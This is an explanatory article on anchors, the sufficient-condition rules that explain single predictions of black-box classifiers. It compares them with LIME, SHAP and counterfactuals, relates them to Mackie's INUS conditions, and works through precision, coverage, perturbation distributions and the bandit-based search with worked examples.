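# Anchors and other sufficient-condition rules as explanations of black-box models, and the objection that they describe only behaviour

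## Explaining one output of a black-box model

Anchors are if-then rules that explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each anchor is a claim that, as long as a few particular features of the input stay the same, the model will almost always return the same output, even if the other features change. For a model that predicts incomes from census records, an anchor might be "if the person's education ended with high school or earlier, the model predicts a salary of no more than $50,000". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe such rules as "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. They put the word in quotation marks, presumably because the rules allow a small share of exceptions. Computer scientists use the term "sufficient reasons" for stricter rules of this kind that allow no exceptions.

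To find an anchor, a program feeds altered inputs to the model and records the outputs. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the method can be used on almost any model. This is also why people disagree about what an anchor explains.

### The model as a function

A classifier is a function f: X → Y that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. X is the set of possible inputs, such as all English sentences or all census records of a certain form, and Y is the set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The methods discussed here all start from one input x and its output f(x), and aim to explain why x got that label.

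If a program is hand-written, you can find out by opening the source code and looking for the responsible line. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. A neural network has no such line. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, until the outputs match the training examples, and nobody decides what any single weight should stand for. Amodei is writing about large generative models with billions of weights, but much smaller networks have the same problem. One of the networks in the 2018 anchors paper has two layers of 50 units each, and the connections between those layers alone have 2,500 weights, with no comments to explain them.

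Examining neurons instead of weights is of limited help. Amodei reports that a few neurons in language models respond to one recognisable word or concept, while the vast majority respond to a mix of unrelated ones. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so several concepts share the same neuron.

One way to avoid these problems is to train only models that a person can read, such as a shallow decision tree or a short list of rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, accept this approach where the readable model is accurate enough, and they allow that some legal settings may require it. They doubt that it can work for text or images. English, for example, has too many words for a short set of rules to judge the sentiment of arbitrary sentences, even without considering negation. They propose letting the model be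 as complicated as the task requires and producing the explanation separately, treating the model as a black box.

A model is a black box here when somebody studies it only through its inputs and outputs, even if they have access to its weights. Studying models this way lets an engineer compare two very different classifiers using explanations in the same format, or replace one with the other without teaching users a new kind of chart. The explanation can also use words even when the model works on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words.

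### Altering the input

Methods of this kind are called "model-agnostic" because they need nothing from the model except its outputs for chosen inputs. Most of them make many altered copies of the input x, run each copy through f, and summarise which alterations changed the output. Most are also "local", meaning that the summary covers only inputs that resemble x. The hope is that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be simple near a single point.

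Somebody has to choose the perturbation distribution, the probability distribution from which the altered copies of the input come. In the 2018 anchors paper, the program alters a census record by keeping some entries and filling in the others from the data. It alters a sentence by swapping words for similar words of the same grammatical type, and an image by laying another picture over parts of it. These choices matter because a summary of the model's behaviour can only reflect the alterations tried.

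Two local explanations of the same model can look inconsistent even when both are accurate, because a flexible model may use a feature differently for different inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limitation from the start.

### LIME

The best-known method of this family is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025.

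Suppose a model returns the probability that a sentence is positive, and we want to explain its output for "This movie is not bad." LIME first represents the sentence in a form that a person can follow, as five switches, one per word, all set to 1. This is the interpretable representation, x′. LIME then turns off random subsets of the switches and removes the corresponding words, which produces variants such as "This movie is bad". It sends each variant z to the model and records the output f(z). It also gives each variant a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures the distance from the original sentence x and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, so close variants count for more. Finally, it fits a linear model g, which takes the variant's switch settings z′ and adds up one coefficient for every word still present. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,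 Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², with a cap on how many words may have a nonzero coefficient. The coefficients are the explanation, and the user sees them as a bar chart of how much each word raised or lowered the "positive" score.

There is decent evidence that LIME identifies features a model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered. Without access to the models' internals, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features on two collections of product reviews. However, these models were small enough to read directly, and LIME is least needed for such models.

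They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the resulting model classified an animal as a wolf whenever there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of the picture. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the image regions LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so some of the shift may come from a second look at the pictures. Still, most of them reached the correct diagnosis without inspecting the model's weights.

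### Where else does "not" count as positive?

The 2018 anchors paper opens with a case that LIME handles less well. An LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word, is trained to label the sentiment of reviews. It labels "This movie is not bad." positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient. The coefficient is accurate near that sentence, but LIME's bar chart doesn't show that it can be wrong elsewhere. A reader who applies it to a second sentence, which the model labels negative because of the words "not" and "good", will wrongly expect "not" to have a positive influence there.

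Suppose that a model returns 1 when a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations (both words, either one alone, neither) are weighted equally, the best-fitting linear model with a constant term is −0.25, plus 0.5 if "not" is present, plus 0.5 if "bad" is present. According to this fit, adding "not" to a sentence with neither word raises the score by 0.5, although the model's output would stay at 0. A sum of separate contributions cannot show that the two words matter only together. LIME's distance weighting would change the figures but leave both coefficients positive.

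Ribeiro and colleagues knew this about LIME. In their 2016 position paper, they used almost the same sentence, "This is not bad.", to promote the method, and noted in passing that "not" and "bad" both got positive weight because only the combination counted. Less than two years later, they used the example to argue against linear explanations.

The user of such an explanation doesn't know how well the line fits or where the explanation stops applying. The first gap is fairly easy to close, and the LIME paper suggested measuring the fit on the sampled sentences and showing the user the result. The second is harder, because the distance weighting fades gradually, with no cutoff. Even with a cutoff, few readers could work out in their heads how far one sentence is from another by LIME's measure of distance. The 2018 paper calls this problem unclear coverage. Knab and colleagues add a complaint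 from the later literature that LIME can give noticeably different explanations of the same input on repeated runs, because each run draws new samples.

An anchor for the same prediction is the pair of words "not" and "bad". If the sentence contains both, the model will very probably return "positive". If either is missing, the reader knows that the rule does not apply.

### A separate method

Anchors are a separate method from LIME, though people sometimes take them for a feature or setting of it because the same people invented both. The inventors did much to create this confusion. *Nothing Else Matters*, the workshop paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented the first version, named the new system "Anchor Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations", or aLIME, and called the older one "linear LIME", which makes them look like two versions of one method. The full paper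 of 2018 drops the name aLIME and contrasts "anchors" with "LIME" throughout.

The distinction is even less sharp in the LIME paper's general method, which lets the fitted model g be anything a person can read, including a decision tree or a list of rules. Linear models were just the first choice. In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (November 2016), the same researchers, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, proposed small computer programs as local explanations and likened the process to decompiling the model's local behaviour.

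An anchor differs from all of these because it is a rule rather than a surrogate for the model. LIME produces a small surrogate model that returns a value for every altered input and is fitted to keep its average error low. The anchor search looks for a rule that covers as many inputs as possible while being reliable enough, and the rule applies only to inputs that satisfy it. Goerke and Lang make the same distinction between surrogate models and rules in their textbook chapter on anchors. The textbook overview *Local Model-Agnostic Methods* lists LIME and anchors as separate entries, and the software documentation in Seldon's *Anchors* presents anchors as an answer to a shortcoming of LIME.

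The workshop version of anchors looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, building it one condition at a time, and its only quantitative test uses simulated users on two tables of data. The 2018 version looks for the rule with the largest coverage, keeps several candidate rules during the search, and adds a study with human participants. People who cite "anchors" without further detail nearly always mean the 2018 version.

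### Behaviour, internal state and mechanism

So far, "what the model does" has meant several different things. A drinks machine helps distinguish them, and MIT's philosophy course *24.09 Minds and Machines* uses one for a similar purpose. A simple version of the machine takes only quarters and sells a Coke for fifty cents.

A Coke machine's behaviour is its mapping from inputs to outputs, however the machine computes it. The first quarter produces nothing, the second produces a Coke, and the third produces nothing again. Anyone can observe this by inserting quarters. The machine's internal state is whatever it keeps track of between receiving a coin and releasing a can. The obvious design stores only whether there is one unspent quarter inside. Another design might count every quarter since installation and release a can whenever the total is even. The two designs behave identically, so a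 customer couldn't tell which one the machine uses.

The mechanism is the parts and how they interact to produce the can. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *What is functionalism* that two machines can go through the same series of internal states by different mechanisms, since one might use gears and pulleys and the other electronics.

A classifier's behaviour is the function f. Its internal state consists of the values it computes between input and output, which in a neural network are the activations of the units. Its mechanism is the units and connections, together with the causal interactions among them that produce the label.

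Strictly, an anchor is a statement about a model's behaviour, and Goerke and Lang stress that the search for one does not observe the model's structure or parameters. Yet it is easy to claim more than this. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the Titanic, and they describe the rule that female passengers in first class survive as an insight into the model's "underlying reasoning".

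Critics object that a rule about inputs and outputs, however accurate, cannot show which mechanism produced the output. Defenders reply that a reliable account of when a model will repeat its output explains something worth knowing, and that many people who ask for an explanation need nothing more.

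## What an anchor claims

Every anchor has a precision and a coverage. Suppose somebody alters "This movie is not bad." many times, always keeping "not" and "bad", and the model labels 97 per cent of the results "positive". The rule "the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad'" then has a precision of 0.97. If they also alter the sentence allowing any word to change, and both words remain in a fifth of the results, the rule's coverage is 0.2.

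In symbols, A is the rule, and A(z) = 1 if the input z satisfies all of its predicates. D is the perturbation distribution, and D(z|A) is the distribution of altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues define the two quantities like this:

prec(A) = E_{D(z|A)}[1(f(z) = f(x))]

cov(A) = E_{D(z)}[A(z)]

The term inside the first expectation is 1 if z gets the same label as the explained input x and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of matching labels. A rule is an anchor for x if x satisfies it and its precision is at least τ, a threshold the user chooses. The 2018 paper uses τ = 0.95.

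Usually several rules pass. A rule that fixes every feature of x always passes, because only copies of x satisfy it, but it is useless for any other input. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore want the passing rule with the greatest coverage, so they maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. The constraint is probabilistic because a program can only estimate precision from a sample. They set δ, the risk they accept of passing a rule whose precision is below τ, to 0.05.

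Precision is calculated by comparing the model's predictions with each other, not with the correct labels. If a model wrongly labels every review containing "not" and "bad" as negative, the corresponding rule has a precision of 1 and is still a good anchor. Precision is also unaffected by the model's confidence, since outputs of 51 per cent and 99 per cent "positive" count as the same label.

Two anchors with similar precision can differ greatly in coverage. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) reports anchors for a model that predicts from census records whether somebody earns more than $50,000. An anchor for a "yes" had five conditions, a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.01, meaning that it applied to one in a hundred records. An anchor for a "no" had two conditions, a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37.

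### A model with three inputs

The definitions are easier to check by hand on a small model. Suppose the model reads three features, each either 0 or 1, and returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3 is 1, and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), and we want to explain that output. In the perturbation distribution, the features are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/2.

The empty rule has no conditions, so it covers every input. The model returns 0 only when x3 is 0, which happens half the time, and x1 and x2 are not both 1, which happens three quarters of the time. It therefore returns 0 on 0.375 of all inputs, and the empty rule has a precision of 0.625. If we hold x1 at 1, the model returns 0 only when x2 and x3 are both 0, and precision rises to 0.75. If we hold both x1 and x2 at 1, the model always returns 1, so precision is 1.0 and coverage is 0.25.

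The only other rule that reaches 0.95 also fixes x3 at 0, which halves the coverage for no benefit. So the anchor is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", the rule most people would give after reading the model's definition.

The explained input also satisfies "x3 = 0", so a search could try that predicate by itself. Its precision is 0.25, far below that of the empty rule, because x3 = 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. Adding a condition can therefore lower a rule's precision, and it can never raise the rule's coverage. Anchors will therefore tend to leave out facts that counted against the output. A reader of "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" does not learn that the model returned 1 in spite of x3.

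### Sufficient, necessary, or enough to change the output

A condition is sufficient for an output if the output occurs whenever the condition holds, and necessary if the output occurs only when the condition holds. In the three-input model, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, because the model also returns 1 for (0, 0, 1).

The anchor "not" and "bad" doesn't imply that the model would change its prediction if the word "bad" disappeared. A reader could easily conclude that it does, by mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Ribeiro and colleagues write that if either word is missing, we don't have enough information to know what the model will do.

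Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, propose measuring both sufficiency and necessity. For a condition c and an output y, the probability of sufficiency is P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1), which for an anchor is its precision. The probability of necessity is P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y), the share of inputs with that output that satisfy the condition. They compare the pair to the precision and recall of a classifier. In the three-input model, the anchor holds for 0.25 of all inputs and the output is 1 for 0.625 of them, so its probability of necessity is 0.4. For the other 60 per cent of inputs with output 1, the output is 1 because of x3.

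Watson and colleagues think that in most applications people want to know what is sufficient for an outcome. Still, their method lists all the minimal sufficient conditions it finds and reports how much of the outcome they account for together. For the three-input model, the list could contain both "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x3 = 1", which together account for every output of 1. An anchor for (1, 1, 0) can't mention x3 = 1, because a rule has to be true of the input it explains. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes sufficient and necessary explanations as incomplete without each other, and reports that many common methods don't reliably identify either the sufficient features or the necessary ones.

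A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For (1, 1, 0), the only single changes that do this are setting x1 to 0 and setting x2 to 0. Bodria and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loan application. The rule "age under 40, income under 30k, education no higher than a bachelor's degree" explains a refusal, while the counterfactual rule "income over 40k and at least a bachelor's degree" describes applicants who would get the loan. A refused applicant would probably prefer the counterfactual.

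Anchors and counterfactuals can point to different features. For the input (1, 1, 1), the anchor with the greatest coverage is "x3 = 1", which has a precision of 1. But changing x3 to 0 does not change the output, because x1 and x2 are enough to keep it at 1. Any counterfactual has to change x3 and one of the others. The two kinds of explanation still overlap a little. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, observe that if x′ is the closest input to x with a different label, then every input closer to x than x′ must share x's label. A counterfactual therefore also identifies a region where the output stays the same, but readers need to know the distance measure to use it.

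Weights instead show how much each feature pushed the output up or down. The earlier examples of weights came from LIME. SHAP, a popular alternative, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Watson and colleagues prove that a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which fixing that feature raises the sufficiency of a set of other fixed features. SHAP weights and anchors can therefore be calculated from the same precision figures, which makes them easy to compare. For (1, 1, 0), x1 and x2 each get a weight of 0.29 and x3 gets −0.21. The weights add up to 0.375, the difference between the precision of the empty rule and 1.

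The anchor leaves out the negative weight on x3, while the weights don't show that x1 and x2 together determine the prediction or that neither does so alone.

### Short-circuits and house fires

The condition x1 = 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for the output, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie explained how a cause can have the same relation to its effect. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagines experts who blame a house fire on an electrical short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know that it wasn't sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a well-placed sprinkler.

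According to Mackie, the short-circuit was part of a set of conditions, including the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, that was sufficient for the fire. The rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it. He calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient. "Necessary" here only means that the part isn't redundant within its own set.

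The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains INUS conditions with the formula "(C1 and C2) or D1", which has the same form as the three-input model. C1 is an INUS condition for the effect, so x1 = 1 is an INUS condition for an output of 1. Each word in the anchor "not" and "bad" is also an INUS condition, at least roughly, given that anchors allow exceptions. "Not" is part of a sufficient combination, and other combinations could also have produced "positive".

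Mackie argues that when people say A caused P, they often imply that A is at least an INUS condition of P, that A was present, that the other conditions in its set were present, and that no sufficient set without A was present. All four are true of x1 = 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), because x2 is 1 and x3 is 0.

An anchor that names x1 and x2 covers everything on this list except the absence of other sufficient conditions. The definitions of precision and coverage don't require checking whether one was also present. For the input (1, 1, 1), "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" still has a precision of 1, even though x3 would have produced the output by itself. Mackie's fire experts, by contrast, rule out other conditions that could have started the fire and made it take the course it did, as part of their job.

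His account also includes background assumptions. He notes that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question, because it could be about people in general or about people already exposed to the virus, some of whom fall ill while others don't. He calls the chosen background the causal field. An anchor's perturbation distribution plays much the same role, with the important difference that it also specifies how often each kind of input occurs.

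### When x3 is nearly always 1

The model and the explained input (1, 1, 0) stay the same, but the perturbation distribution changes so that x3 is now 1 in 92 per cent of samples. The other two features are still 1 half the time.

| Rule | Precision, x3 = 1 in 50% | Coverage | Precision, x3 = 1 in 92% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty rule) | 0.625 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
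| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| x3 = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

"x1 = 1" now has a precision of 0.96, above the threshold of 0.95, and twice the coverage of the old anchor, so it becomes the preferred explanation. ("x2 = 1" does equally well, and a program would have to break the tie.) The explanation now has one fewer condition, although the model hasn't changed.

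The new anchor passes mainly because of x3. Of every 100 samples with x1 = 1, 96 get an output of 1, and 92 of those 96 have x3 = 1. Only the other four depend on x1 and x2 alone, as the explained input does. Among samples with x3 = 0, like the explained input, the anchor is right half the time.

Suppose, to adapt Mackie's house example, that arsonists burn down 92 per cent of the houses in a town, and that a house they spare burns down only if it has both a short-circuit and flammable material. The rule "a house with a short-circuit burns down" would be very reliable there. But it would be a poor explanation of a fire in a house the arsonists spared, because it leaves out the flammable material.

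The anchor changes again if x3 is 1 slightly more often. Once x3 is 1 in more than about 93.3 per cent of samples, the empty rule reaches a precision of 0.95. It is then the best anchor by definition, because it has the greatest possible coverage, and it means that the model almost always returns 1, whatever the input. If x3 is 1 in less than 90 per cent of samples, the rule needs both x1 and x2. The same output of the same model can therefore have an anchor with two conditions, one condition or none, depending on the distribution.

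Watson and colleagues quote a causal measure defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability that a condition is a sufficient cause. It measures how often the effect would occur if somebody brought the condition about in cases where both are absent. For x1 = 1, the relevant inputs have x1 = 0 and an output of 0, so x3 must be 0 in all of them. Setting x1 to 1 produces an output of 1 whenever x2 is 1, which is half the time. The probability is therefore 0.5 however common x3 is, whereas the precision of "x1 = 1" rises from 0.75 to 0.96 as x3 becomes more common. Pearl's measure still depends on how common x2 is, and so on the choice of distribution.

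The anchor "x1 = 1" is still an accurate statement about how the model treats inputs drawn from that distribution, and anyone predicting outputs for such inputs would be right to use it. But an anchor depends on the distribution as well as the model, and it may hold for reasons that do not apply to the case it is supposed to explain.

### Where the altered inputs come from

The 2018 paper uses a different perturbation distribution for each kind of data, and each has its own weaknesses.

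For text, swapping words for similar ones is sensible because it keeps the altered sentences coherent and as long as the original. But it also means that the precision of the rule "not" and "bad" is calculated from five-word sentences built like "This movie is not bad." The rule shown to the reader doesn't include that restriction, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that it holds for a 30-word sentence in which "not" and "bad" are far apart.

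One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a visual question-answering system on a photograph of a dog. Asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", it answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The altered questions included "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", and the answer was still "dog". The anchor does reveal something real about the model, since most of the question clearly has little effect on the answer. But when they asked what colour the wall was, in a question that also begins with "What", the system answered "white". That question is shorter and has a different grammatical structure, so the perturbation distribution for the first question would never produce it. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the system will answer "dog" to "many questions" about the image, which is a safer claim than the rule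 itself.

For tables, the replacement entries all come from a single row of a validation dataset. This preserves the relationships among the replaced entries but can break their relationship with the fixed ones. If the rule contains "relationship = husband", the program can combine it with the other entries from a woman's row. The model's training data probably contained no such record, so its output may not mean much.

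One could instead measure precision only on real rows that already satisfy the rule, but then a rule could score highly even if the model ignores the feature it names. A standard objection to Mackie's account of causation raises a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes factory hooters in Manchester that sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. The hooters don't send the Londoners home, but Mackie's account as it stands counts them as a cause because the two events have a common cause. Suppose a model uses only the entry for sex and predicts a high income for men. Nearly all real records with "relationship = husband" belong to men, so that rule would have a precision close to 1 even though the model doesn't use the relationship entry. Writing "husband" into randomly chosen rows, as the program does, creates some odd-looking records, but it shows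 that the model's outputs don't change and the rule does no better than the empty rule.

The conditions of an image rule are patches of similar pixels, and in the samples another picture covers the rest. When Ribeiro and colleagues explain why the image classifier Inception-V3 labelled a photograph "beagle", the anchor consists of parts of the dog. They call the perturbation distribution "quite unrealistic" and the resulting images "admittedly bizarre". In some of them the beagle is underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body, and the classifier still predicts "beagle" with more than 90 per cent confidence. They take this as evidence that the network doesn't need legs or a plausible setting to recognise the breed.

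That inference seems fair for those images, since the network did label them "beagle". The meaning of the precision figure is less clear, because it is an average over pictures that nobody will submit. In its section on limitations, the paper acknowledges that these perturbations gave some insight but can't support comparisons between explanations of different images. It describes the design of realistic distributions as an unsolved problem for every method that alters inputs.

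### Predictions near a decision boundary

Sometimes only very long rules meet the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married white man in the census data, aged between 29 and 37, with a high-school education and a blue-collar job. The model gives a probability of 0.57 that he earns more than $50,000, so it only just predicts "yes", and almost any change to his record flips the prediction.

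His anchor has nine conditions, which fix his country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age band, sex, education and occupation. Only the type of employer, capital gains and weekly hours remain free. The rule describes the model accurately, but hardly anybody else satisfies it. The authors concede that it offers little insight beyond showing that the prediction is close to a boundary, and that LIME's weights might be more useful here, as long as readers don't apply them too widely.

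An anchor can be long even when the model is confident. Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, trained 1,000 small decision trees on simulated star clusters to predict from six measurements whether a cluster contains a medium-sized black hole. They then applied the model to 161 real clusters and computed anchors for its predictions. The anchor for a cluster called NGC 2298 has conditions on all six measurements, although the model's confidence was over 0.99. The anchor for NGC 6401 also has conditions on all six, which is less surprising because the confidence there was only 0.54.

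A short anchor doesn't guarantee wide coverage either. The one for NGC 5986 has only three conditions, on the cluster's luminosity and two radii, with a precision of 1.000 and a coverage of 0.006. That coverage is one cluster in 161, so the rule probably covers no real cluster except the one it explains. Another of their anchors has a precision of 0.87, well below the 0.95 of the 2018 paper. Readers need both precision and coverage to judge whether to rely on an anchor.

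### Testing anchors on real inputs

If precision depends so much on artificial samples, it makes sense to measure it on real ones too. Dasgupta and colleagues offer a framework for doing this with any method that explains individual outputs. They replace the perturbation distribution with μ, the distribution of inputs found in practice, and define two measures of how faithful an explanation is to the model.

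Suppose a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Sufficiency is the probability that another photograph with a zebra also gets the label "savannah", even if its explanation is different, such as "contains a baobab tree". Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. For an anchor, local sufficiency is precision calculated under the distribution μ, while consistency has no fixed relation to precision.

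A census record shows how sufficiency and consistency can differ. Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, for a 38-year-old farm or fishery worker whom the model expected to earn no more than $50,000. The anchor from the lower threshold applied to 7,438 test records, and the model gave 7,049 of them the same label, so its sufficiency was about 0.95. The program had returned this anchor as the explanation for 2,364 records, all of which had that label, so its consistency was 1.0. This is unsurprising because the program would never choose the anchor for the 389 exceptions, which have the opposite label. As an explanation of that label, the anchor would have a precision of about 0.05.

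For somebody who learns a rule and applies it to a new case, sufficiency is the measure that matters. Here, a stricter threshold raised sufficiency only slightly and made the rule apply to far fewer records. The anchor from the 0.95 threshold had a sufficiency of 0.98 but applied to only 1,690 records. One of its three conditions was an upper limit on "fnlwgt", a census estimate of how many people a record represents. The model may well use that number, but few people would accept it as a reason for somebody's income.

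Dasgupta and colleagues also tested anchors on film reviews, using a simple linear model that labels their sentiment. Averaged over reviews, anchors scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.54 for consistency. An explainer that always highlights the first word of the review scored 0.48 and 0.37. One that reads the model's weights and highlights the word with the largest scored 0.71 and 0.69.

The sufficiency of 0.61, which is low for rules meant to have high precision, is probably an underestimate. An explanation scores zero unless it applies to at least two reviews in the sample. An explainer that highlights every word of a review is perfectly faithful by definition, yet it scored 0.0 on both measures because no two reviews were the same. Anchors are affected less, but 44 per cent of the reviews had an anchor that no other review shared. The comparison with other explainers is more informative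 than the score itself. Anchors did better than highlighting the first word, but worse than a method with access to the weights.

The framework still depends on a distribution, because somebody has to choose μ. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrate this by splitting the census data into two populations. They assigned people at random, but with odds that depended on income, so that one population had a larger share of high earners. The consistency of all four methods they tried differed between the populations. Anchors were the most consistent in one population, with 0.934, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other, with 0.885. They advise against using any explanation method on a new population without testing it there first. They point out that an explanation of an animal classifier that ignores marsupials might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

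## Finding an anchor by querying the model

In the 2018 paper, the married man whose prediction is near the decision boundary has a census record with 12 entries. A rule can fix or ignore each entry, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules are true of his record. A 30-word sentence has more than a billion such rules.

Precision is the other difficulty. To calculate it exactly without looking inside the model, a program would have to run the model on every input that satisfies the rule. We could do this by hand for the three-input model because it has only eight possible inputs, but 12 entries with ten possible values each make a trillion records. (Programs that read a model's weights can sometimes settle the matter by proof, at a cost that climbs steeply with the model's size.)

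Ribeiro and colleagues therefore estimate precision from samples and examine only a small share of the rules. They considered generating one huge set of altered inputs and running an existing rule-learning program on it, but this would take far too many queries, especially for text. Their own program selects which rules to sample further during the search.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

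The simplest search starts from the empty rule. It forms candidates by adding each predicate of the explained input to the rule separately, estimates the precision of each candidate and keeps the one with the highest estimate. If that rule meets the precision threshold τ, the search ends. Otherwise, it repeats these steps to add another predicate to that rule. For a record with 12 entries, the search evaluates at most 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 candidates.

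This version can't undo a bad choice. Suppose a model returns 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are equal, ignoring x3, and we want to explain its output for (1, 1, 0). Fixing any one of the three inputs leaves precision at 0.5, so the candidates tie and the program may well start with the irrelevant "x3 = 0". It then has to add both other predicates, and the resulting rule has half the coverage of "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1".

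The full version, a beam search, keeps the best B rules after each round instead of one:

1. Extend every rule in the beam by one predicate, in every possible way.
2. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Keep the B candidates with the highest estimated precision.
4. If any of them meets the threshold and covers more than the best anchor so far, record it as the new best.
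5. Repeat until no candidates are left, then return the recorded anchor.

The second step loses nothing, because adding conditions never raises a rule's coverage. It also requires no queries, because checking whether an altered input satisfies a rule doesn't involve the model. With B = 10, the program examines at most 610 of the 4,096 rules for the census record.

### Candidate rules as slot machines

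The program still has to find the most precise candidates in each round without wasting queries. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and wants to identify the one that pays out most often, using as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine, and a pull consists of drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule and querying the model. The pull scores 1 if the label matches that of the explained input and 0 otherwise, so a rule's average score is its precision.

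The program uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. For each candidate, the algorithm maintains an estimate p̂, the share of matches among N samples, and an interval that very probably contains the true precision. The slides of Kaufmann (2016), *The information complexity of best-arm identification*, give the formula for such intervals, as used in a sister algorithm called KL-Racing:

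lower bound = min{q : N·d(p̂, q) ≤ β}

upper bound = max{q : N·d(p̂, q) ≤ β}

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It is 0 when p and q are equal and grows as a true precision of q fits an observed share of p less well. The interval therefore contains every value of q that is still plausible after N samples. A larger β widens the interval. β rises slowly as samples accumulate and is larger when δ is smaller.

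At every step, KL-LUCB draws one more sample for the candidate with the highest estimate (the leader) and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound (the rival). The round ends when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound. KL-Racing instead samples all surviving candidates equally often and eliminates the worst. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence that choosing which candidates to sample works better than sampling them all equally.

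KL bounds suit anchors particularly well because they are tight for precisions close to 1. If all N samples match, the lower bound is e^(−β/N). With β = 5, this bound passes 0.95 after 98 matching samples. With an older formula, which replaces d(p̂, q) with 2(p̂ − q)², it would take about 1,000.

### A search on the three-input model

Suppose the program looks for an anchor for (1, 1, 0) on the three-input model, where each feature is 1 half the time. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses B = 1, τ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and a constant β of 5. The three candidates in the first round have true precisions of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which the program has to estimate from samples, starting with 20 for each candidate. The table shows one way the round could go.

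| Candidate | Estimate and bounds after 20 samples each | Estimate and bounds at the end of the round | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 0.80 (0.46 to 0.97) | 0.754 (0.701 to 0.803) | 700 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.75 (0.40 to 0.96) | 0.750 (0.696 to 0.799) | 700 |
| x3 = 0 | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.60) | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.60) | 20 |

After 20 samples for each rule, the gap between the rival's upper bound of 0.96 and the leader's lower bound of 0.46 is 0.50, so sampling continues. "x3 = 0" gets no more samples, because its upper bound of 0.60 never makes it the strongest rival. After 700 samples for each of the top two rules, that gap is 0.098 and the round ends. Without the tolerance, the round might never have ended, since the two rules are equally precise.

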